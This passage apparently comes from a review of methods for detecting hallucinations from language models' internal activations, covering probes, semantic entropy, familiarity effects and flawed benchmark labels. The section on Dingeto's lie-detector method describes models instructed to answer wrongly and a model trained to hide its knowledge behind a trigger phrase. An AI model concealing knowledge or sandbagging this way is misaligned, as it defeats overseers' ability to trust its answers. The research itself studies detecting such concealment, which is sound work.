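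A probe applied at the end of the question gives the same score for every answer the model might sample, so it can only predict whether the model is likely to succeed. A probe applied to the exact answer can score each sample differently, and Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among 30 answers to the same question. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. The question's difficulty can't explain the gain, because it was the same for all 30 answers.

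The researchers also sorted the trivia questions by the pattern of the 30 answers and trained a probe to distinguish each pattern from the rest. Questions that produced more than ten different answers were easy to identify, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. Questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder, at 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy also misses these errors. But the low AUROCs don't prove that the activations for these errors resemble those for right answers. If they lie between the activations for firm right answers and wild guesses along some direction, a linear probe can't isolate them, because it can only pick out one end.

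Probes transferred poorly to other datasets. Most transfers had AUROCs above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so no result could fall below 0.5, and a probe that ranked answers backwards at 0.3 would score 0.7. When they subtracted the score from the lowest logit alone, little of the probes' advantage remained. The exceptions were transfers between datasets that require similar skills, including the three that test recall of facts (trivia, questions that combine several facts, and questions about film roles). They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of one general one. This is less of a problem for measuring recall, because a detector of fabricated facts doesn't have to work on questions about pronouns.

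### Scoring every name and date in a long text

All these probes are designed for responses that contain one answer. A biography or a legal summary contains dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, with no list of correct answers to check them against. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for as many specific details as possible about science, medicine, history, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then picked out the entities in each response, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify.

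The instructions to Claude required an entity to be correct in its context, so a real person in the wrong role should count as an error. Obeso and colleagues treated both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail that a search fails to find gets the same label as an invented one. The labels also contain mistakes. In a test with planted errors, Claude missed about a fifth of them.

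The probe applies the usual formula to every token, at a layer 95% of the way through the model. Its training is more unusual, because the labels cover whole phrases while the error may sit in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The researchers combined two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × token-wise loss + ω × span-maximum loss

The token-wise loss compares each token's score with the label of the entity it belongs to, and treats tokens outside any entity as not hallucinated. Tokens inside an entity count ten times as much, because the far more numerous tokens outside entities would otherwise dominate the loss. The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score within each entity.

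If the four tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the token-wise loss, which averages −ln p over the tokens, is 1.58 because it penalises the three low scores. The span-maximum loss is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the date were real, the same 0.9 would give a span-maximum loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, so every token in a supported entity has to score low. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, weight shifts from the token-wise loss, which gives the probe plenty of examples to learn from early on, to the span-maximum loss, which lets it focus on the most informative token.

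Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version of the probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. The adapters change the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect, whereas the linear probe reads them unchanged. The adapters' success is therefore weaker evidence about what the unmodified model computes. The adapters can also change what the model writes, unless the training penalises such changes.

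These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains general questions that call for long answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions. The researchers kept the medical questions and the mathematics problems out of the training data.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the token | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
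| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The comparison on long texts is a little unfair to semantic entropy. The researchers cut each text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. If a text is listing the cities that a scientist worked in, the entropy can be high even if the model remembers them all, as in the Beatles example. The two token-level measures have a similar weakness. The trivia set is easier than ordinary use because it contains only questions that the model got right in all five tries or wrong in all five.

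The linear probe is also not always the best method. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, next-token entropy beat it on trivia, 0.938 to 0.918, and semantic entropy matched it on mathematics. Reading the activations has a clear advantage on long texts, where asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, and training it to answer that question barely helped.

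An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model catches 65% of the hallucinated ones, and the probe with adapters catches 72%. On a set of hard factual questions, Obeso and colleagues also used the probe with adapters to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token scored above 0.5. The model went from attempting 76% of the questions to attempting 19%, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. This removed about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones.

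A phrase can be false even when each entity in it is real. For example, a person may never have been "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", though the academy and the year are both real. Claude sometimes labelled the whole of such a phrase, so the probe's unit is usually a name or a number but occasionally a claim. The number of flagged entities therefore only approximates how much of the text is made up.

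### From long texts to short ones, and to mathematics

Probes trained on long texts also worked well on short ones. On trivia, a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on long responses came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia transferred poorly to long texts, where they stayed about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long texts, however many training examples they had. A trivia response has one answer in a predictable place, so a probe trained on it may never learn to ignore the rest of a paragraph.

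The mathematics result is more surprising, since the training labels had nothing to do with calculation. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probe detects correctness more broadly, which may be right. But each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances to score high. If hard problems lead to longer solutions, length alone would produce some of the effect. The result also seems to conflict with the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found. One possible reason is that this probe was trained on many subjects and kinds of response, while each of the earlier probes was trained on a single dataset.

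### When the text comes from another model

Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and had each model process text that the others had written. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's responses or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. The main results in the table above also depend on this transfer between models, because the researchers pooled responses from all five. Only about 9,000 of the 25,000 training examples for Llama-3.3-70B were its own.

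When Llama processes a text by Mistral, Llama's activations contain no record of what happened inside Mistral. Llama receives the same tokens whether Mistral recalled a date or made it up. A probe that works on Llama's activations in this setting must therefore be using information available to a reader, which seriously weakens the claim that it detects the act of recall.

A probe on Llama's activations might detect what another model made up in several ways. As Llama processes "The capital of Connecticut is", it predicts the next word, and later layers can register whether the word that follows matches. The probe would then be comparing the claim with Llama's stored knowledge. The probe may also respond to the kind of detail in the text, since exact page numbers and minor court cases are more likely to be made up, whoever writes them. Finally, models train on much the same material, so a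 name that is unfamiliar to Llama is probably also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the text, and the probe could use that unfamiliarity as a cue.

Larger detectors did better on every model's text, and text by smaller models was easier to check. Both patterns would be expected if the detector's own knowledge matters, but larger models also have larger adapters, which could also help explain why larger detectors did better.

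The activations at a token depend on the tokens so far, and nothing in the activations marks who chose those tokens. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no way to tell their own tokens from a third party's. When a probe reads the activations at "Hartford" in a response by the same model, the model has already picked the word and is now processing it as input. Attention may still carry forward traces of the recall from the earlier positions where it happened. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it shows that a probe can do almost as well without such traces, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the probe uses them.

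The difference affects the ratio most when the model that wrote the text and the model that reads it know different things. Suppose a small model guesses from the sound of a name that an author was Swedish, and the guess is right. A large model that has stored the fact would give the claim a low hallucination score, so the claim would count as recalled although the small model made it up. A cleaner test would have two equally able models process the same texts and check whether each has an advantage on the texts it wrote. Kadavath and colleagues found a small effect, which suggests that the advantage exists but is modest.

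### Does the probe's score depend on the question?

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the information in a probe's score comes from. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two built for reasoning, on four sets of factual questions. For each answer, they recorded whether a linear probe judged it right or wrong. They then ran the same question and answer through the model again, using attention knockout to stop all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".

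Luo and colleagues called an answer *question-anchored* if the probe's verdict changed and *answer-anchored* if it stayed the same, reasoning that in the second case the probe must be relying on the answer's own words. The question-anchored answers were right more often and were about more popular subjects. They conclude that models encode truthfulness through the link between question and answer when they have the relevant knowledge, and through patterns in the answer alone when they don't.

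The two groups are defined by the probe's own behaviour, so it is close to true by definition that the probe's scores shift a lot in one group and little in the other. This limits what can be concluded from comparing them. Still, a signal that depends on the subject seems closer to recall than one that doesn't. "Columbia" on its own is neither true nor false, so a probe without the question can only use clues such as how famous the name is.

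A single mechanism could also produce most of the other differences. For example, a probe might call 50 of 100 answers right, 40 of them correctly, and call the other 50 wrong, although 10 of those are right. If blocking the question makes the probe call every answer wrong, as it might when the answer no longer fits anything before it, all 50 verdicts of "right" flip and the other 50 stay the same. The question-anchored group is then 80% accurate and the answer-anchored group 20%. The first group will also contain the more popular subjects, because it has more correct answers and those are more often about popular subjects.

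The same explanation would cover two further tests by Luo and colleagues. In one, they used only questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with a subject from another question. The probe's verdicts flipped far more often in the question-anchored group, but a right answer that the probe had already called wrong can't flip to "wrong". In the other test, they removed the question, which would have the same effect on each group as blocking it.

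They originally expected two mechanisms because they saw two peaks, one near zero, in a measure of how strongly the attention from question to answer influences the probe's loss. The measure multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the loss, and that slope is close to zero whenever the probe is confident and correct. Some answers in the peak near zero may therefore be ones that were easy for the probe, rather than ones for which the question was irrelevant.

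Two findings suggest that the division into two groups reflects more than the probe's initial prediction. First, a classifier predicted an answer's group from the unaltered hidden states with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three models. If the group depended only on the probe's initial prediction, a linear classifier should have predicted it almost perfectly. Second, separate probes for the two groups, weighted by that classifier, detected errors better than a single probe did. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on questions about obscure subjects and from 0.70 to 0.75 on real search queries. Averaging two ordinary probes gave much smaller gains.

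A fairer test would compare only answers that started with the same verdict, such as those the probe first classified as right. If the answers in this group that kept their verdict without the question still concerned rarer subjects than those whose verdict changed, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

Even then, the knockout would show how the probe reached its score, not how the model reached its answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked the subject in a similar way but measured the change in the model's output probabilities, which bears more directly on recall. Running both measurements on the same answers would show whether the model's answer tends to depend on the subject when the probe's score is question-anchored.

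## Do the signals track truth, stored knowledge or mere familiarity?

When a model answers correctly, it has usually stored the relevant fact, and the question tends to be about a name that appeared often in training. Because truth, stored knowledge and familiarity usually occur together, we can tell which one a signal tracks only by testing cases where they differ.

| Case | Is the answer true? | Does the model have relevant stored knowledge? | Is the name familiar? |
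|---|---|---|---|
| False answer from a strong association with a famous subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| False answer about a famous subject, on a fact the model never learned | No | No | Yes |
| Deliberately wrong answer to a question the model can answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guess about an unknown subject | Yes | No | No |

To distinguish stored knowledge from familiarity, researchers need famous subjects with missing facts, like the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Karpathy.

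### False answers that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues studied false answers that come from strong associations. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They left out relations such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a person's name.

The paper's example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He taught law there. (The paper's example of a true statement, that he studied there, is wrong.) The error draws on what the model learned about him, so blocking attention to his name should change the output a lot. If a model invents a father for an obscure person, blocking the name should change little, because the model can produce a man's name from the rest of the prompt.

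The cut-off between associated and unassociated errors is the average change among right answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, a perfect truth detector would classify 28.5% of answers as true. A perfect recall detector that counted associated errors as recalled would classify 40% as recalled, and 29% of those would be false.

Right answers and associated errors also look alike inside the model. In both, attention in the middle layers carries a lot of information from the subject to the last token, as in the three-step recall mechanism. The hidden states at that token then become less similar across prompts, because each takes on information about a different person. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, falls from about 0.9 in the early layers to about 0.2 by layer 25. For unassociated errors it falls only to about 0.5, because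 the hidden states still mainly reflect the prompts' shared wording.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the researchers sorted the errors by how much the subject mattered. But the definitions don't require associated errors to overlap with right answers, as they did. The silhouette coefficient is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones. Measured against right answers, it was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors.

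Cheang and colleagues then trained probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried three signals that don't require the activations. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were as follows.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the hidden states at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
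| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral-7B, the last-token probe reached 0.92 and 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the LLaMA probe caught 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of the right answers.

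Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After LLaMA learned to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly.

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) originally concluded that internal states encode only patterns of recall and not truthfulness. The version published in July 2026 says that they "mainly" reflect recall. The softer wording seems to fit an AUROC of 0.69, which is clearly above chance, but the rule for sorting the errors could produce that figure by itself.

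### What the cut-off does to the results

Many right answers must lie below the cut-off, and Cheang and colleagues didn't test them for lucky guesses. Luck probably matters less here than for nationalities, because a model will rarely guess a birth date or a spouse's name correctly.

However, the rule probably misses many errors that come from strong associations. If half of the right answers fall below the average, and these errors depend on the subject as much as right answers do, the rule would identify only half of the errors. It identified 1,406, so the true number would be about 2,800, and the share of answers that drew on something learned about the subject would be 51% instead of 40%.

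The rule can also create a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with truth. If right and wrong answers depended on the subject to the same degree, with half of each below the average, the rule would still label the more dependent half of the wrong answers associated and the other half unassociated. A score that measured only this dependence would rank every associated error above the below-average half of the right answers and do no better than chance against the other half. Its AUROC for separating associated errors from right answers would therefore be 0.75, and the same reasoning gives 0.75 for the unassociated errors.

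The probe's score of 0.93 is well above that level, so unassociated errors differ from right answers. Its score of 0.69 is not well above it, and a probe could reach 0.69 by detecting how much the subject influenced the answer, so that score is not evidence that the activations encode truth.

### Popularity as a rival explanation

Page views, which are measured without using the model, separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.06 below the best probe. They also nearly matched KEEN in one of Gottesman and Geva's tests.

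Models learn more about subjects that many texts mention, so even a perfect measure of stored knowledge would correlate with page views. Popularity therefore can't simply replace stored knowledge as the explanation, but the comparison does show that an AUROC of 0.93 is weak evidence for anything more specific than fame. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) similarly argues that good results from hidden states don't prove that they add information beyond the model's output, unless researchers compare them with a baseline that combines several output signals.

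A stricter test would compare right answers with unassociated errors about equally famous people. Page views can't be used to tell associated errors from right answers, so that comparison comes close to controlling for popularity, and the best probe's score drops to 0.69 on it. But associated errors also draw on learned associations, so a probe should do badly on them whether it detects fame or recall.

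### Familiar athletes, invented details

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, published in July 2026, Grzegorz Brzezinka compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He used the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. For people, he asked the models, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence."

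Brzezinka started from the idea that recall might concentrate a model's activity in few units while invention spreads it out. To measure concentration, he squared each activation in an MLP layer, divided it by the total to get a share pᵢ, and added up the squared shares:

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and 1/IPR estimates how many units carry the activity. Four equal activations give an IPR of 0.25, or four units. Activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.58, or about 1.7 units. He also computed the entropy of the units' shares of the activity, and measured both at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

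For each model and category, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. A trained linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Brzezinka picked the best layer after seeing the results, which inflates the scores, but the best layer rarely exceeded about 0.71 when he shuffled the labels. He also reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so the figures show that the groups differ but not that activity is more concentrated for famous names.

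He then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude judge them. An athlete counted only if all five answers were right.

| Model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Right under a strict judge | Right under a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

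The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also failed some answers because a length limit cut them off, so the lenient counts are probably closer to the models' stored knowledge. Across all 126 athletes, the share with fully correct answers rises with model size from 0% to 15% under the strict judge, and from 5% to 26% under the lenient one. The internal signal hardly changes with size, and a perfect familiarity detector would classify the same third of the athletes as known for every model.

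The measures also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so invented spellings alone can't explain the signal. Spelling does have some effect, because the same measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, even though both should be about equally unknown to the models. Fame itself could still explain the difference between the famous and obscure athletes, since the two groups were chosen to differ in fame.

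The flat signal is also less informative than it looks, because telling celebrities from invented people is so easy that the AUROC has no room to rise. Even a model that has stored only Lewandowski's sport has more information about him than about someone who doesn't exist. Brzezinka's test of two Gemma 4 models on the same Polish questions gives better evidence. Their AUROCs on athletes and musicians were only 0.66 to 0.87, yet under the strict judge the larger Gemma model gave fully correct answers about seven famous athletes, compared with none for the smallest Bielik. If the signal followed the ability to answer, it should have been stronger in Gemma. These Polish names probably appeared more often in the Bielik models' training data. Since the names are equally famous in both tests, the signal seems to depend more on a model's exposure to a name than on public fame or the ability to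 answer.

The most direct test is whether the signal separates right from wrong answers about the 42 famous athletes, and it did so inconsistently. In the comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The 0.93 came from the largest model, which answered wrongly about nine athletes and correctly about 33. With so few cases, choosing the best layer can produce a high score by chance. The experiment doesn't show that activations predict accuracy about familiar people, but it is too small to rule that out.

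Semantic entropy from five samples did worse at separating famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83. Brzezinka concludes that it works better for correctness, where it reached 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 on the three larger models. But he calculated those figures over all the athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, and tested the activation measures only on the famous ones. If every answer about an obscure or invented athlete counts as wrong, a detector that perfectly recognised famous names and used no other information would score 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89. Semantic entropy's results on correctness could therefore come entirely from familiarity.

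The wording of the question also affected the probe. Probes trained on one category usually worked on the others, but a few trained on cities did badly on people, with AUROCs as low as 0.64. The questions about cities began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about X?" for both cities and writers, a probe trained on writers identified known cities almost perfectly. Training on cities and testing on writers still gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.98, so the wording explains only part of the problem.

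### A reading that falls when a model unlearns

A single score for a name can't show whether the model knows a particular fact. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this limit by comparing several answers to one question. The method is based on a police technique in which an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one.

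Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state at the last token of each option. On questions the model can answer, he subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one, and averages these differences to get a direction w:

w = average of (right option − mean of wrong options)

For a new question, he multiplies each option's state by w and treats the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. Because all the options belong to the same question, a famous subject alone can't make the right one score highest.

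He instructed eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A general signal of truth should have worked on both groups, since the right option is equally true in both. The wording of the options doesn't explain the result. In a related test on a model trained to give wrong answers, a classifier given only the options' text found the right one 30% of the time, compared with 82% using the activations.

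Dingeto also tested what happens after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. For this test, a question counted as known only if the model had originally answered it correctly in every rotation of the answer options. This excludes most lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among four options would pass once in 256 attempts. After a method called RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the recognition rate for these known questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

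A signal of stored knowledge should drop like this, but a low reading is weak evidence that a fact is gone. RMU pushes the model's hidden states on the forbidden topic towards a random direction, which scrambles the numbers that the method reads, and the facts may survive in the weights. Dingeto accepts that light retraining can bring some of the knowledge back. He also trained a model to hide its recognition. The reading fell to 34%, against 31% for unknown questions, although the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

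The effect was also less specific than Dingeto suggests. When he removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell to 34% on cybersecurity questions, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry, where this halved its advantage over chance. This result comes from one training run.

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues compare models that can pick an answer but not generate it with people who can't recall a name but are sure they would recognise it. A method that relies on answer options would count such facts as known, and so overstate how much the model recalls in ordinary text. Dingeto's version for open questions partly addresses this by using the model's own sampled answers as the options. It picked the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance and 56% by taking the most frequent sample.

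### Suppressed answers

Peleg and colleagues also looked for knowledge that no longer appears in a model's output. Their measure, activation fragmentation, compares a text about a known subject with a copy in which the names are changed, such as "Harry Potter" to "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" to "Crystal Academy". Subtracting the copy's hidden state from the original's should cancel the effect of the shared wording and leave what the model associates with the original name.

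The researchers repeated this for about 100 questions, averaged the differences in ten groups and measured how far apart the group averages pointed:

fragmentation = 2 − 2 × average cosine similarity

The result is 0 if all the groups point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. In LLaMA-3-8B it was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, where the results were 1.12 and 1.15, respectively.

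This comparison has a flaw besides the difference in fame. The Harry Potter questions all come from one fictional world, so the same few substitutions recur. The questions about invented authors are a random sample of 100 from a set covering 200 people, so they would typically include about 80 people, each with a different replacement name. Subtracting "Alex Ryden" from "Harry Potter" many times will give similar vectors even if the model knows nothing about the books, while 80 different substitutions will give scattered ones. The label "known" is also too strong, because the ten models answered only 4% to 32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. A fair test would compare one famous fictional world with one invented world, using the same number of names.

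Peleg and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to stop giving answers about a subject by reversing the usual training objective. Its output no longer overlapped with the correct answers, but the fragmentation measure hardly changed, so the measure doesn't depend only on what the model writes. However, a signal that only tracked familiar names would also have stayed about the same, because the model can still recognise "Harry Potter" after it stops answering questions about him.

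To connect the measure with facts, the researchers tried to recover the suppressed answers by including five example questions and answers in the prompt. Across 44 or 45 models, lower fragmentation was associated with more successful recovery (rank correlation −0.51), which is some evidence that the measure reflects recoverable knowledge. But average recovery was close to zero for every unlearning method, so the correlation rests on small differences. For two other ways of recovering answers, the related measures showed the opposite relationship.

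### Weighing the three explanations

Truth is the least convincing general explanation of the signals. Probes mostly fail on associated errors, and Dingeto's method finds true options only when the model can answer the question. *The Confidence Manifold* provides the best evidence for truth, because its probes detected common misconceptions that models repeat consistently. But models may have read many texts that correct these misconceptions, so the probes could be detecting stored corrections. The weights are unlikely to contain a correction for a false belief about an ordinary person's father.

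Familiarity explains most of the readings that researchers take at a name or at the end of a question. It fits the Bielik results and may account for part of KEEN's success. Gottesman and Geva raised a subject's KEEN score by training a model on paragraphs about that subject, but those paragraphs also repeated the name. They could have separated the effect of the facts from the effect of the repetition by training a second model on texts that mention the name equally often but contain no facts about the subject. If the score rose just as much, it would be measuring familiarity.

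Dingeto's comparison of options is the best evidence for a signal of stored knowledge, because it depends on the link between a question and a particular answer. But that link may not amount to knowledge. He tested the method on questions that the models could answer correctly, so his results don't show what happens when a model has firmly learned something false. If a model had learned that Obama was born in Chicago, the method would probably select Chicago over Honolulu.

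## Do the signals carry over to new questions, models and kinds of text?

Researchers have mostly tested these signals on questions like the ones they used to build them. To measure how much of a model's output is recalled, the signals must also work on questions and texts that nobody has labelled. Earlier results were mixed. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between datasets. Entropy probes lost less performance than correctness probes, and Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over from long texts to short ones.

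### How a detector learns a shortcut

A detector can fail on new data because it has learned something that merely accompanies wrong answers in its training set. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset in which models respond to supplied material and human annotators mark the statements that the material doesn't support. RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a source rather than recall, but the same problem can arise with factual questions.

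RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, 82% of the data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 34% to 35% in the other two tasks. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else therefore catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 12% of the others. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates:

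0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

On the same data, a semantic entropy probe scored 0.71, SAPLMA 0.70, and ReDeEP, then the leading method, 0.73 to 0.75. The data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. So a detector trained on all three tasks could get most of its score by recognising the prompt's format.

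Computing the AUROC within each task exposes the shortcut, because the format no longer varies. ReDeEP's score fell to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. A simple logistic regression on the activations reached 0.64 to 0.69 within the tasks, so the activations contain some information about errors. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on another, it scored only 0.45 to 0.56. These transfer scores may be slightly too low, because the researchers used the layer that worked best on the three tasks combined, and the shortcut may be easiest to read from that layer.

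*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) explains that factual questions offer shortcuts of their own. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict many of its errors from the topic alone. The probe can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Incomplete answer keys add a third shortcut. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and the probe can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong.

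Seo and colleagues propose taking a probe's score and subtracting the score it could get from information about the question alone. If the full probe reaches 0.80 and the question alone gives 0.72, information about the model adds 0.08. This can understate how much information about the model the probe uses, because the subtraction counts everything the two sources share as coming from the question.

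Some datasets reveal the answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of the six datasets it examined include both a correct and a hallucinated answer there. On one of them, HaluEval, the paper's probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the score fell to 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B had to write its own answers to the same questions.

### Labels that favour some detectors

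A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. It rates the match from 0 to 1 based on how much of each text the sequence makes up, and researchers count answers rated below a threshold, often 0.3, as hallucinated.

Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The shared sequence is one word long, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. Because the answer is a full sentence, the harmonic mean of 1 and 1/6 is 0.29, and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination.

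*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how this affects six detectors that need no training labels, using answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of short questions. It compared ROUGE labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, which judged the meaning of each answer. In a sample of 200 answers that people also checked, only 40% of those ROUGE labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini labelled as hallucinated. The sample was chosen to include answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE is probably more accurate in ordinary use.

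The largest drop was for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own tokens. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 under the better labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, but the detector's margin over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) shrank by about three quarters. Poor labels don't inflate every score, since the average for semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral but rose slightly with Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760.

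Length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold and were labelled wrong, whether or not they were right, so a detector that gives long answers high scores will match the labels. Random labelling errors would instead pull an AUROC towards 0.5. Length also has some real predictive value. Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, when the prompt included example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The study didn't test trained probes, but a probe trained on ROUGE labels would probably learn to use length too.

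When a capable model replaces ROUGE for labeling answers, the labels can still depend on how hallucination is defined. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers by three small models and compared them with labels from seven language models acting as judges. They gave the judges different definitions of hallucination. One counts any claim that the short reference answer doesn't support, and another counts only claims that contradict the reference or are false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore counts as a hallucination only under the first definition.

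GPT-5.4's labels depended heavily on which definition of hallucination it was given. Human annotators found hallucinations in 51% of Mistral's 300 answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the answers under the first definition, including 144 of the 147 in which the annotators had found none, and 59% under the second. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was within about four percentage points of the human rate under both definitions. Even the best combinations of judge and instructions agreed with the human labels slightly less than two human annotators agreed with each other.

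### Training on TriviaQA, testing elsewhere

If probes fail on new questions because they learn the length or style of wrong answers, better training labels might help. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They had each model answer TriviaQA questions and appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was correct. Each word followed equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the probe could not predict the label from an answer's length alone.

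The probes were trained only on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval, without its passages, and on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. The table gives AUROCs. The non-linear probe is a small neural network. The last column is for the same kind of network trained the usual way, to predict from the end of an answer whether the answer is right.

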